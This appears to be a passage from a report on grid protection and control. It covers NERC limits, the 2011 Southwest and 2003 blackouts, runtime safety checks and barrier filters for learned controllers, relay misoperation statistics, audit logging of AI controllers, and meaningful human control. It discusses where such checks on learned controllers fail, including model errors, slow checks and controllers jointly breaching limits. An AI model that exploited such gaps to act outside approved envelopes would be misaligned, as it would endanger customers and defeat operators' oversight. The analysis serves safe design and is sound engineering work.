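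Learned controllers also have to compete with conventional ones that adapt to changes in the grid. Many modern relays can store several groups of settings and switch between them when the grid changes, and France's zone controllers adapt to new measurements by solving written equations. In both cases, engineers can still read the rules. The case for learning is strongest where an emergency involves too many conditions for a table of settings and leaves too little time to solve the equations. Emergency load shedding may be such a case, but a grid operator would need evidence from its own network before letting a learned controller do it, even if a runtime check could block the controller's worst actions.

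## How can an operating envelope limit a fast controller?

An operating envelope is the set of grid conditions or control actions that people have approved in advance as safe. If a separate program blocks every action that would leave the envelope, people can limit a controller without approving, or even understanding, each of its decisions. Grid operators have long kept the whole grid within such limits. But in September 2011, a grid in the southwestern United States blacked out while operating well within its limits, because the limits were wrong.

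### Limits and deadlines

Engineers find a limit by raising the flow on a line or group of lines in a computer model, removing one element at a time, and noting the highest flow at which the grid survives each loss. A line might carry 600 MW without overheating after the worst loss, but only 550 MW without the voltage falling too far, so the operator has to keep the flow at or below 550 MW.

North American rules call this a system operating limit. If exceeding it could cause instability or a cascade over a wide area, it is an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL), and the operator has a deadline for returning within it. The deadline can vary by IROL but may not be longer than 30 minutes. NERC's standard *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) forbids a transmission operator to stay outside an IROL past its deadline. The operator must also assess the state of the grid at least every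 30 minutes and start a prepared plan whenever it finds that the grid has exceeded a limit.

A 30-minute deadline is useful when a line is heating slowly, but if the next failure would start a cascade within seconds, the operator has to reduce the flow before anything fails. Someone therefore has to decide which limits are dangerous to exceed. MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*, a summary from a regional entity, explains that NERC's standards gave no specific list of criteria for this, so organizations developed different thresholds.

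### Approving, arming and firing

In a remedial action scheme, people and machines each make part of one fast decision, over several years. In the two-line example, either line can carry 600 MW alone, and the scheme trips a generator if one line fails while the two together are carrying more than 600 MW.

| Step | Who or what does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Engineers and the reliability coordinator, months or years ahead | The scheme may trip up to 200 MW if a line opens |
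| Arm | Control-room operators or software, for the conditions of the hour | Off at 580 MW, armed for 200 MW when the flow reaches 800 MW |
| Fire | Conventional logic, in a fraction of a second | Line A opens and the scheme trips 200 MW |

Arming a scheme needlessly can do harm, as can failing to arm it. If somebody leaves this one armed at 580 MW and line A is lost, the scheme disconnects 200 MW of generation that line B could have carried. TOP-001-6 requires transmission operators to monitor the status of the schemes in their area.

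NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), standard PRC-012-2, covers the approval of these schemes. The owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it, and must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service. At least every five years, the planning coordinator checks that the scheme still works and does not interact badly with other schemes or protection. The failure of a single component must not stop the scheme from working when it is needed, or make it operate by mistake and start a cascade. NERC applies lighter rules to schemes that could not cause serious harm by failing to operate or by operating by mistake.

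A learned controller could fit into this arrangement if it chose only from a fixed list of actions approved by engineers. Each retraining would probably require a new review, because the standard requires one for any functional change, including any change to the scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors.

### The Southwest blackout of 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500 kV line in Arizona tripped on a major route carrying power west to San Diego. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California, Mexico, had no power. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have survived the loss of a single line. The relays and schemes that spread the failure were all conventional.

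The line, Hassayampa–North Gila, was carrying 1,372 MW, below its limit of 1,800 MW. The other main route into the San Diego area, a group of five 230 kV lines called Path 44, was carrying 1,302 MW, below its limit of 2,200 MW. FERC and NERC (2012), whose staff investigated the blackout, concluded that both limits were invalid because losing one line had caused a cascade at flows far below them.

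Much of the lost line's power moved onto a lower-voltage network belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a local utility. Grid operators had not properly accounted for this network in their studies, partly because it ran at only 92 kV. Two of its transformers reached 130 percent of their normal rating. IID had set their relays to trip at 127 percent, a little above the emergency rating of 110 percent, and the relays disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds.

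More equipment tripped over the next ten minutes, and each loss pushed more power onto Path 44. Control-room staff at the California grid operator saw that the path was over its limit and believed they had 30 minutes to reduce the flow. But an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would disconnect all of the path's five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes (A), or about 3,100 MW. No organization was monitoring that threshold.

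| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:37:41 | Two more IID transformers trip | About 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A zone 3 relay trips an IID line | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | IID's S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the S Line, which linked IID to San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects Path 44 | 0 |

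The S Line scheme was meant to protect a transformer that was at only 38 percent of its normal rating when the scheme acted. San Diego was relying on the generation the scheme tripped, and had to draw the same power over Path 44 instead. In the investigators' simulation, if the scheme had tripped only the S Line, the current would have settled at about 7,730 A and only IID would have lost power.

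Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, had not studied its effect on the grid. It classed the scheme as a "safety net" for extreme events and believed that such schemes did not need a study. The simulations suggested that if the scheme had fired by mistake on an ordinary day, it could have blacked out San Diego when demand there was above about 3,500 MW. Demand exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010.

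It is unclear whether people could have prevented the separation. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut about 240 MW of load within two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. If 3,100 MW corresponds to 8,000 A, that cut would have lowered the last figure before the separation by about 620 A, from 8,700 A to about 8,080 A. This was still just over the threshold, although the relay waited longer when the excess was smaller. The operators would probably have had to cut more load, and they could have planned for that only if they had known about the threshold.

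FERC and NERC found that the loss of the 500 kV line should have had an IROL with a deadline of essentially zero. Grid operators in the western region had not recognized any IROLs because they assumed that a grid kept within studied conditions would never need them. FERC (2015) announced the last of six settlements over the blackout, in which WECC, then the region's reliability coordinator, agreed to pay a $16 million penalty.

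### Checking each action before it happens

Grids already use a conventional device, the synchro-check relay, to check an action before it happens. When a line trips, the phase angle between its two ends widens, and reconnecting it at too wide an angle can damage generator shafts. The relay blocks the circuit breaker from closing if the angle is above a setting. In 2011 Arizona Public Service told other operators that it could restore its 500 kV line quickly. The company's relay allowed no more than 60 degrees, but the angle was about 72, according to the investigators' simulation. Reducing it to 60 would have required shifting about 1,800 MW of generation.

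A runtime check does the same for a learned controller:

1. The controller reads the measurements and proposes an action.
2. A model of the grid predicts what would happen if the action went ahead.
3. The check compares the prediction with the envelope.
4. If the prediction is inside, the check passes the action on unchanged.
5. If it is outside, the check sends a fallback action that people have chosen beforehand, and records that it did so.
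6. The process starts again with new measurements.

For line limits, the test in step 3 can be very short. The program divides each line's predicted flow by its limit and blocks the action if any result is above 1.

Suppose the voltage is high in the two-line example and a learned controller proposes switching off line A, because a lightly loaded line produces reactive power. If the lines are carrying 800 MW in total, the model predicts 800 MW on line B, which is 1.33 times its limit, so the check blocks the action and leaves both lines on. If they are carrying 540 MW, the predicted flow on line B is 0.90 times its limit and the action goes ahead.

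But line B is then the only link to the city, and one lightning strike on it would cut the city off. To enforce the N-1 rule, the check would also have to simulate each possible next failure after each proposed action. On a grid with 59 lines, that takes roughly 59 simulations per action instead of one.

The check does not need to reproduce the controller's calculations, so engineers can read and approve a grid model, a list of limits and a fallback instead of trying to interpret thousands of learned parameters.

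### The Grid2Op experiment

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a check of this kind on Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. The controller, a neural network, was trained by reinforcement learning on a small 14-bus grid. At each step the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The check simulated one step ahead and blocked any action that would load a line above 98 percent of its limit. A run ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps.

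| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 30 runs | Learned policy, no check | 164.3 | 92% |
| | Learned policy with check | 187.6 | 89% |
| | "Random safe" policy | 102.1 | 96% |
| Line outage, 20 runs | Learned policy, no check | 50.35 | 121% |
| | Learned policy with check | 158.0 | 114% |
| | Two-level policy with check | 200.0 | 85% |

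The check helped most after a line outage, when it made the learned policy last about three times as long. Peak loading still averaged 114 percent, so the check did not keep the lines within their limits. A likely reason is that the outage itself overloaded a line, and disconnecting another line often makes an overload worse. Malik's main text describes the fallback as the safe action closest to the one proposed, but the appendix describes it as doing nothing, which would leave an existing overload in place.

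A check cannot make a bad controller good. The "random safe" policy, which apparently chose at random among actions that passed the check, lasted only about half the run in normal conditions. The best results came from a two-level design, in which a higher-level policy chose from a list of network layouts known to be safe. After an outage, this design needed the check 0.25 times per run, compared with 23.6 for the ordinary policy.

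Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. The ordinary policy survived all 200 steps there without the check, so this test gives no evidence that the check prolongs survival. The results are averages with no measure of how much the runs varied, and 20 or 30 runs would include few rare failures.

These tests concern slow events. Each step in Grid2Op's standard test grids represents five minutes, so 200 steps cover less than 17 hours. The ordinary policy without a check lasted about four hours after an outage. The simulator calculates a settled flow at each step and does not represent generators losing synchronism or voltage collapsing between steps. The tests therefore support using such a check against line overloads, the problem France's zone controllers handle, but provide no evidence about decisions that take milliseconds.

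### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a faster kind of check, because it replaces the simulation with a formula. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The controller may then take any action that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that engineers choose. Far from the edge, h is large and the grid may move towards the edge quickly. Close to it, the grid must slow down, and at the edge it may not go any further. If the condition always holds, a grid that starts inside the envelope stays inside. Mathematicians call this forward invariance.

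For example, suppose the lowest acceptable frequency is 59.3 Hz, so h is the frequency minus 59.3, and α is 0.5 per second. A 60 Hz grid with 240 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy is suddenly 2 GW short of power. By the earlier formula, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second if nothing responds. The filter signals batteries to supply just enough extra power to satisfy the condition.

| Frequency (Hz) | Fastest fall allowed (Hz per second) | Battery power needed (GW) |
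|---|---|---|
| 59.9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 59.7 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 59.5 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 59.4 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 59.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

The guarantee depends on the batteries having that much power. If they can supply only 1.5 GW, the filter can no longer meet the condition once the frequency drops below about 59.43 Hz. The frequency keeps falling at about 0.06 Hz per second and passes the limit two seconds later. The guarantee also assumes that the model is right, and that the measurements and the batteries' response are fast and accurate.

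Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, addressed some of these assumptions. Their ideal filter calculates the response of all the inverters together, which is impractical because it needs a central computer and a model of the grid. They designed an approximate substitute that runs separately at each inverter, using only the local frequency and an estimate of how fast it is changing. They then calculated how far the frequency could stray from its course under the ideal filter, given the filter's own delay, changes in load and measurement errors. An engineer could use this estimate to set the limit a little higher, so that a small violation does no harm. They tested the method in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus grid. This is better evidence about fast events than the Grid2Op experiment, but both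 the filter and the controls it supplements follow written equations, so the test did not show how the filter would work with a learned controller.

*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change directly from frequency readings can amplify noise. If two readings 0.02 second apart are each wrong by 0.002 Hz in opposite directions, the calculated rate is wrong by 0.2 Hz per second. In the example, that corresponds to a 1.6 GW error in the estimated shortage. Averaging over a longer time reduces the error but delays the response, so engineers have to design the measurement and the filter together.

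The same article suggests placing a barrier filter over automatic generation control. In its simplified model, the flow on each line changes in proportion to the corrections sent to power stations. The filter could therefore calculate the smallest change to those corrections that keeps every line within its limit.

Researchers have also tried to train controllers to stay within such limits. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites work on reinforcement learning for voltage control with a built-in stability constraint, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) draws on similar research into robot navigation. A controller trained this way should need fewer corrections, but it still needs the runtime check unless someone can prove that it always stays within the limits.

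### Verifying a neural network

Engineers can use formal verification to seek such a proof before the controller enters service. It can prove that a neural network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested.

A tiny network shows how this works. Let x be the voltage's difference from normal, in percent. The network has two units, and each one outputs zero unless its sum is positive:

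unit 1 = max(0, −x)

unit 2 = max(0, −x − 2)

load to cut, in percent = unit 1 − unit 2

An engineer wants to prove that the network never cuts more than 3 percent of load while the voltage is within 5 percent of normal. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Unit 1 can reach 5 and unit 2 can be as low as 0, so this method can only show that the cut is at most 5 percent, which is too weak to prove the 3 percent limit. An exact method checks each case. If the voltage is normal or high, both units are zero and the network cuts nothing. If the voltage is up to 2 percent low, only unit 1 is active and the cut is at most 2 percent. If it is lower still, both units are active and the cut is exactly 2 percent. The cut therefore never exceeds 2 percent, which proves that the network stays within the limit.

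A network with 128 such units could have up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by ruling out large groups at once, but the work can still become impractical as networks grow.

The proof covers only the neural network. It shows that the controller will not cut more than 3 percent of load, but not that cutting 3 percent is enough or that the voltage reading is correct. To prove anything about the grid's response, engineers have to include a model of the grid, and the result then depends on that model. Retraining changes the network, so they would have to repeat the proof each time. But they do all this work beforehand, so it doesn't slow the controller during an emergency.

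### How an envelope can fail

A runtime check can approve dangerous actions if its model is wrong. Suppose the check allows flows up to 98 percent of a line's limit, and the model predicts 580 MW on a line with a 600 MW limit. The action passes at 97 percent, but if the actual flow is 5 percent higher than predicted, the line carries 609 MW. A wider margin would cover an error of this size, but no ordinary margin makes up for something missing from the model, such as the South Australian wind farms' limit on voltage dips. Engineers can find some errors by comparing each prediction with what actually happened.

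Sometimes a controller has no safe action left. If line A fails while the two lines are carrying 800 MW, doing nothing leaves line B overloaded, and disconnecting line B cuts off the city. Tripping 200 MW of generation would solve the problem, but only if somebody has already authorized it and arranged reserves near the city. The envelope therefore has to exclude conditions in which no approved action would keep the grid secure after the next failure, as the N-1 rule does. Engineers also need a rule for emergencies in which every option breaks some limit. Such a rule might let line B run overloaded for ten minutes before cutting off any customers. Engineers have to decide in advance which harm is worse, because nobody will have time to discuss it when the line fails.

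The fallback needs as much study as the controller. The San Onofre scheme, for example, was a last resort that could black out a city by itself. A person can reasonably take over from a controller that acts every five minutes, but not from one that acts in a tenth of a second.

A check can also be slower than the event. If one simulation takes 20 milliseconds, testing 60 possible actions takes 1.2 seconds, which is negligible on a five-minute cycle. But if the frequency in a small island is falling by 6 Hz per second, it will drop by more than 7 Hz before the check finishes. Malik reports that the learned policy and the check together added negligible time compared with the simulator's own calculations, but does not compare it with the time available in a real emergency. For faster events, engineers could calculate the approved actions in advance, as they do for remedial action schemes, or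 use a barrier formula or a verified network. If these are also too slow, as they may be for clearing a fault, an ordinary relay is the safer choice.

Several controllers can break a limit together while each stays inside its own envelope. Suppose a line has 60 MW to spare, and two controllers each propose to add 50 MW at the same moment. Each action would be safe alone, so both pass their checks, but together they put the line 40 MW over its limit. Giving each controller a fixed share of 30 MW prevents this, but wastes capacity whenever one of them doesn't need its share. A central program could approve the requests one at a time, but the controllers would then depend on communication links. The 2011 blackout had the same cause on a larger scale, since the S Line scheme followed its settings and pushed Path 44 further past the San Onofre threshold. NERC's rule of checking for such interactions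 every five years suits schemes that rarely change, but it would be much too slow for controllers that their owners retrain every few months.

Engineers can avoid many of these dangers by making the envelope very tight, but the controller may then be useless. In the outage test, the check blocked the ordinary policy in about 15 percent of the steps the policy survived. If a check blocks a controller much more often than that, the fallback is in effect running the grid, and the owner might as well install only the fallback. A tight envelope also costs money, because lines carry less power than they safely could, so the owner will want to widen it. Engineers can help show whether that is justified by simulating what would have happened if each blocked action had gone ahead. Arizona Public Service made a similar change after 2011. Its studies found that it could safely reconnect the 500 kV line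 at angles of up to 75 degrees, and it raised the relay's setting from 60 degrees to 70, leaving a 5-degree margin.

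## What can a review after the event find out and change?

Arizona Public Service could raise its relay's limit because engineers studied the 2011 blackout and found that 60 degrees was stricter than the grid needed. Nobody can stop a relay that acts in a tenth of a second, but people can find out later why it acted and change how it will act next time. A review needs records detailed enough to follow events that took milliseconds, and somebody with the power to make owners fix the problems it finds.

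### Reconstructing a three-minute cascade

Thousands of events occurred on the grid during the fastest part of the 2003 cascade, from 16:10:36 to about 16:13. Investigators had to put these events in order before they could tell causes from effects.

Reviewers can draw on several types of record. A disturbance recorder samples voltage and current many times in each cycle. A modern relay stores what it measured and which of its rules made it trip. Control-center computers cover far more of the grid but usually store a value only every few seconds. In 2003, Michigan's control-center computer recorded line flows every two seconds, which was too slow to capture the fast power swings, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. In one swing, the flow between Ontario and Michigan changed by 5,800 MW in little more than a second. Faster recorders at two places in Ontario captured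 it, and one recording also showed generators near Detroit slipping out of step.

The recorders' clocks also have to agree. Three lines in Michigan tripped at 16:10:36.2, 16:10:36.3 and 16:10:36.8. If the clock for the first line had been one second fast, investigators would have put that trip last and might have mistaken a cause for an effect. Many recorders now take their time from GPS satellites, but somebody still has to set up the timing correctly. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) describes a company that replaced a failed GPS clock, configured the time service wrongly and temporarily lost all monitoring and control of its grid.

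A sequence of events can still be wrong even if every clock is right, so the Task Force's modelers tested theirs by simulation:

1. They built a model of the whole eastern grid as it stood from 15:00 to 16:05:50, seconds before the Sammis–Star line tripped.
2. From there they moved forward in steps of a quarter of a cycle, or 240 steps for each second. The model included relays, generator controls, load shedding and the behavior of customers' equipment.
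3. They compared the calculated flows and voltages with the recorded ones at each moment.
4. If the two differed too much, they checked whether a recorder had the wrong time, or whether an event they had thought unimportant had affected the outcome.

The model matched the records closely up to 16:10:40, which took about 70,000 steps. The modelers could then change one condition and see whether the outcome changed. Modeling of this kind led to the finding that automatic load shedding on low voltage might have limited the cascade.

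Most of the generators that shut down did so after 16:10:40. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how the cascade began and spread through Ohio and Michigan, but much weaker evidence of why some areas later lost power and others kept it.

Investigators can also use a poor match, such as the gap between the South Australian wind farms' simulated and actual output, to identify which owners to question about their settings.

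### How North America counts relay errors

Inquiries on this scale are rare, but North America has a permanent system for ordinary relay errors. After a relay opens a breaker, NERC's standard PRC-004 requires its owner to determine, generally within 120 days, whether the relay acted correctly. If it was a misoperation, the owner normally has 60 days after finding the cause to write a plan for correcting it. Owners also send their data to NERC every quarter. In parts of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, a committee of protection engineers reviews these reports, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025).

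The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection systems operated. NERC gives both counts for North America.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

At the 2020 rate, there would have been about 150 more misoperations in 2024. NERC found the decrease in the rate statistically significant, but part of the drop from 2023 to 2024 may only reflect that protection systems operated 8 percent more often in 2024. With the 2023 number of operations, the same 1,085 misoperations would have given a rate of 6.1 percent. Some misoperations happen when there is no fault, so their number need not rise with the number of faults.

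Regional figures suggest that the improvement is real and began earlier. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the misoperation rate fell from above 11 percent in 2016–2019 to 7.22 percent in 2024, according to its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55 percent for the western grid in 2024, after a decade of decline, and its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6 percent for the upper Midwest and central plains in 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

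In the northeast, by contrast, the misoperation rate rose from 7.4 percent in 2020 to 12.3 percent in 2024. NERC partly attributed the increase to flooding and a change in how one company reported. But some equipment also misoperated repeatedly before its owner finished correcting the original problem.

Across the continent, incorrect settings and relay failures remain the most common causes of misoperations. On the western grid, misoperations from incorrect settings rose by nearly 60 percent between 2023 and 2024, although the overall misoperation rate was low. An older study, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category, so relays trip when they shouldn't (a security failure) much more often than they fail to trip when they should (a dependability failure).

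The remaining errors have not become milder. NERC scores each misoperation by its likely effect on the grid, and the typical score has hardly changed in five years. Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analyzed in 2024, compared with 46 of 70 the year before. Some of these events probably qualified for analysis because equipment had tripped when it should not have, so the share is weak evidence of how often a misoperation leads to a larger failure.

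The count also leaves out much of the equipment behind recent surprises. When the Virginia data centers moved to backup power in 2024, they did not have to register with NERC, so nobody counted their transfers as misoperations. Engineers also cannot learn from a rate what to do differently. NERC (2026) told protection engineers in Texas in July that a working group planned to publish its first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of the year, with detailed cases instead of statistics.

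### The European expert panels

European grid operators grade each incident on a common scale. A blackout is grade 3, the highest, which meets the threshold for an investigation by the regional coordination centres. The conclusions of their investigation into the Iberian blackout became part of the expert panel's report, according to *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, a notice from TSCNET, one of the centres. The panel published the facts in 2025 and its account of the causes in 2026, nearly a year after the blackout.

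Several of the panel's recommendations would make the next investigation faster. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants a permanent framework for sharing data among grid operators, local network companies and generators, so that investigators don't lose time negotiating legal terms for each event. The panel also wants these companies to hold joint drills that test, among other things, whether they can deliver data in a standard format within 24 hours of a major event.

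Reviewers need to collect evidence quickly because recorders can overwrite old data and owners change their equipment. Ørsted updated the Hornsea wind farm's software a day after the British power cut of 2019, and from then on anyone who wanted to reproduce the fault would have needed a copy of the old version.

The panel also asked for a standard way to save a model of the whole European grid immediately after a major event. The model would record which lines were in service and what each plant was producing. Each grid operator knows its own area best, so investigators would need to combine models from different operators. If they combined a Spanish model from 12:30 with a French one from 12:33, the flows at the border would not agree, and they might mistake the difference for part of the disturbance.

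Routine checks of ordinary trips could reveal problems before a blackout. If a solar plant disconnects at 430 kV when the rules require it to stay connected, it has the kind of wrong setting that contributed to the Iberian cascade, and the owner can then correct it. High voltage had disconnected generators in Spain before April 2025, so checks of those trips might have exposed some of the faulty settings.

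### Why companies may withhold records

A recording that explains a blackout can also show that its owner broke a rule. A company that expects a fine or lawsuit, as several in Spain now may, has good reason to release only what the law requires, and only after its lawyers have read it. A company may also release only the records that help its case.

Protecting companies from all penalties would make data easier to get, but it would also weaken their reason to follow the rules. It may be better to penalize missing or late data more heavily than most of the errors the data would reveal. That requires settling the format, deadline and permitted uses of the data before an event, when nobody knows which companies the records will reflect badly on.

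### Do owners act on what reviews find?

The relay rules adopted after the 2003 blackout are the clearest case of a review changing what devices do. NERC adopted a loadability test within six months of the blackout, and the test is now part of an enforceable standard, so the settings have certainly changed where owners comply.

The effect on blackouts is much harder to measure. The misoperation rate covers every type of protection, so its decline does not isolate the effect of this rule. In the southwestern blackout of 2011, a zone 3 relay again tripped a line during a cascade, although on a lower-voltage network than Ohio's. The northeast has had no blackout as large since 2003, but nearly 38 years passed between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. If such blackouts occurred at random once every 38 years on average, the chance of going 23 years without one would be about 54 percent, even with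 no changes to relays.

By contrast, change came slowly after reviews of solar plant failures. NERC had explained by 2017 why inverters in California were disconnecting during grid faults. On 9 May 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, cut solar output by about 1,100 MW, and NERC and Texas RE published their findings that September. On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa cut solar output by about 1,700 MW, and some of the plants failed in similar ways. FERC ordered mandatory standards in 2023 in Order No. 901 (cited in a Federal Register notice, 2026). The ride-through standard took effect only in October 2026.

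The Iberian panel found that the root causes of the blackout closely resembled those of an incident in southeast Europe in June 2024, according to Power Magazine. It therefore began by amending two recommendations from that earlier investigation, on indicators of rapid voltage change and on plans for voltage support. But the voltage collapsed in the 2024 incident, whereas in Spain it rose too high. Only ten months separated the two events, and the first investigation took up much of that time, so grid operators had little chance to act on its findings. The Iberian case is therefore weaker evidence against review than Odessa, where the same type of equipment failed twice in the same area.

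In many cases people knew about the problem but were slow to correct it. Late responses to known or repeated problems were among the five most common human and organizational root causes of the events NERC analyzed from 2020 to 2024. Spain made an overdue change to its voltage control rule within seven weeks of the blackout, long before the panel had finished its work. The damage seems to have prompted the change more than any new technical finding did.

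Legal force also helps turn a review's findings into changes. FERC and NERC can now enforce standards, which the Federal Power Commission could not do in 1965. The European panel's recommendations are voluntary, so they change equipment only if grid operators, regulators or governments adopt them. Even a mandatory standard may come late, as the one for solar plants did.

Smaller events give engineers more opportunities to learn. In its review of 2025, as summarized by the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC counted two times when data centers removed more than 1,000 MW of demand and many more when they removed over 100 MW. NERC recommended that the industry keep publishing incident analyses and lessons learned. A loss of 100 MW rarely endangers a large grid, but it may reveal a counting rule that thousands of other machines share.

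### What a learned controller has to record

Investigators can usually start with a conventional relay's settings and log, but they may have much less to work with for an AI system. An expert told Wilden of Utility Dive in October 2026 that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs and actions afterwards. The expert was discussing utilities' AI in general, and most of that AI does not operate equipment. If a utility could not trace the inputs and actions of a learned controller with authority over the grid, investigators would be unable to explain the controller's part in a blackout.

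A useful record would contain at least the following.

| Record | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and of its runtime check | A retrained version may respond differently to the same measurements |
| Inputs as the controller received them, with times | A late or false reading may explain the action |
| Proposed action | It shows what the controller would have done by itself |
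| Executed action | It shows what the runtime check allowed and what the equipment did |
| Internal memory and random numbers, if the controller uses any | Without them, the same inputs may produce a different action |

Storage is a minor obstacle. The small network described earlier, with about 11,000 parameters, would take up roughly 44 kilobytes per version. Recording its 100 inputs 240 times a second would produce about 8 gigabytes a day. The owner could keep the full record for a few weeks and save the part around each disturbance permanently.

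Joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners in several other countries already recommends some of this. It advises owners of critical infrastructure to log the inputs and outputs of AI systems and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, so that reviewers can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. Its example of an audit trail, with times, inputs and outputs, is for a maintenance tool that can read data but not control equipment. A fast controller needs the fuller record in the table.

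### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

Suppose a learned controller responds to a fault by proposing to cut 120 MW of load. The runtime check blocks this and sends its fallback, a cut of 50 MW, and the voltage recovers. Anyone who looked only at the executed action would think the controller had worked well. The proposed action reveals a near miss, which reviewers can investigate by replay:

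1. They run the saved version on the saved inputs. It should propose 120 MW again. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete and they cannot trust the later steps.
2. They find that the controller received a voltage of 85 percent from one substation, while an independent recorder there measured 93 percent. They change only that reading, and the controller proposes 50 MW. The false reading made the difference.
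3. They put the false reading back and run the latest retrained version. If it also proposes 120 MW, the retraining has not removed the weakness.

Reviewers can repeat such a test thousands of times with small variations, which nobody could do with the New York operator who hesitated in 1965. In this respect a learned controller is easier to investigate than a person, if its owner kept the records.

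However, a replay cannot show what would have happened next if the controller had cut 120 MW, because the voltage would have risen further and every later measurement would have been different. Reviewers need a simulation of the grid for that, and their conclusion will depend on how well the simulation matches the recordings, as in 2003. A replay also explains only the case being replayed. The joint guidance calls it an open question whether the available tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

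After each review, the owner can still add the case and its variations to a set of tests that every new version of the model must pass before it goes into service. Other companies that use the same model need the case too. The guidance asks AI vendors to tell customers when the vendors discover that a product may give bad advice or act inappropriately. A contract could also require the vendor to pass on the test cases.

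*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators consider the growing use of AI to manage utilities a new risk to critical infrastructure. Their inventory of utilities' AI would be a stronger check if each company also had to replay one past decision in front of the regulators, because a company that couldn't do this would find out before an accident.

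Review would also have to become faster. Owners usually have 120 days to identify a misoperation, so an owner that retrained its controller every three months could replace it before the deadline. By the deadline, the new version might have repeated the error at hundreds of sites. The owner may therefore have to stop retraining, or return to conventional control, until reviewers know whether the controller was at fault.

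Engineers can do some of this work before anyone is harmed. They can run the controller on live measurements without letting it act, and record what it would have done while conventional devices operate the grid. After each disturbance, they compare the recorded actions with what the grid needed. But if the emergency the controller is meant for occurs once every five years on average, a one-year trial has only about an 18 percent chance of including one. The owner would have to supplement the trial with recordings from other grids and simulated emergencies.

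## Is a decision made in advance still human control?

People can choose a relay's setting beforehand and study its records afterwards, but nobody makes a decision when it acts. Whether people still control the decision depends on what control means. Much of the thinking about that question comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The phrase still has no agreed definition, but it roughly means that people must direct an automated decision and answer for it in substance, not only in form.

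### Tracking and tracing

The most developed account comes from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make it somebody else's. The philosophers treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

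Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

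Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and its possible effects, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account. The decision that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that control doesn't require a person to be close to the effect in time or space.

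The tracing condition requires one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

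### Applying the conditions to a relay

A line relay exists to disconnect faulted lines and leave healthy ones alone. To track that purpose, it must trip when there is a fault, which protection engineers call dependability, and must not trip when there isn't, which they call security.

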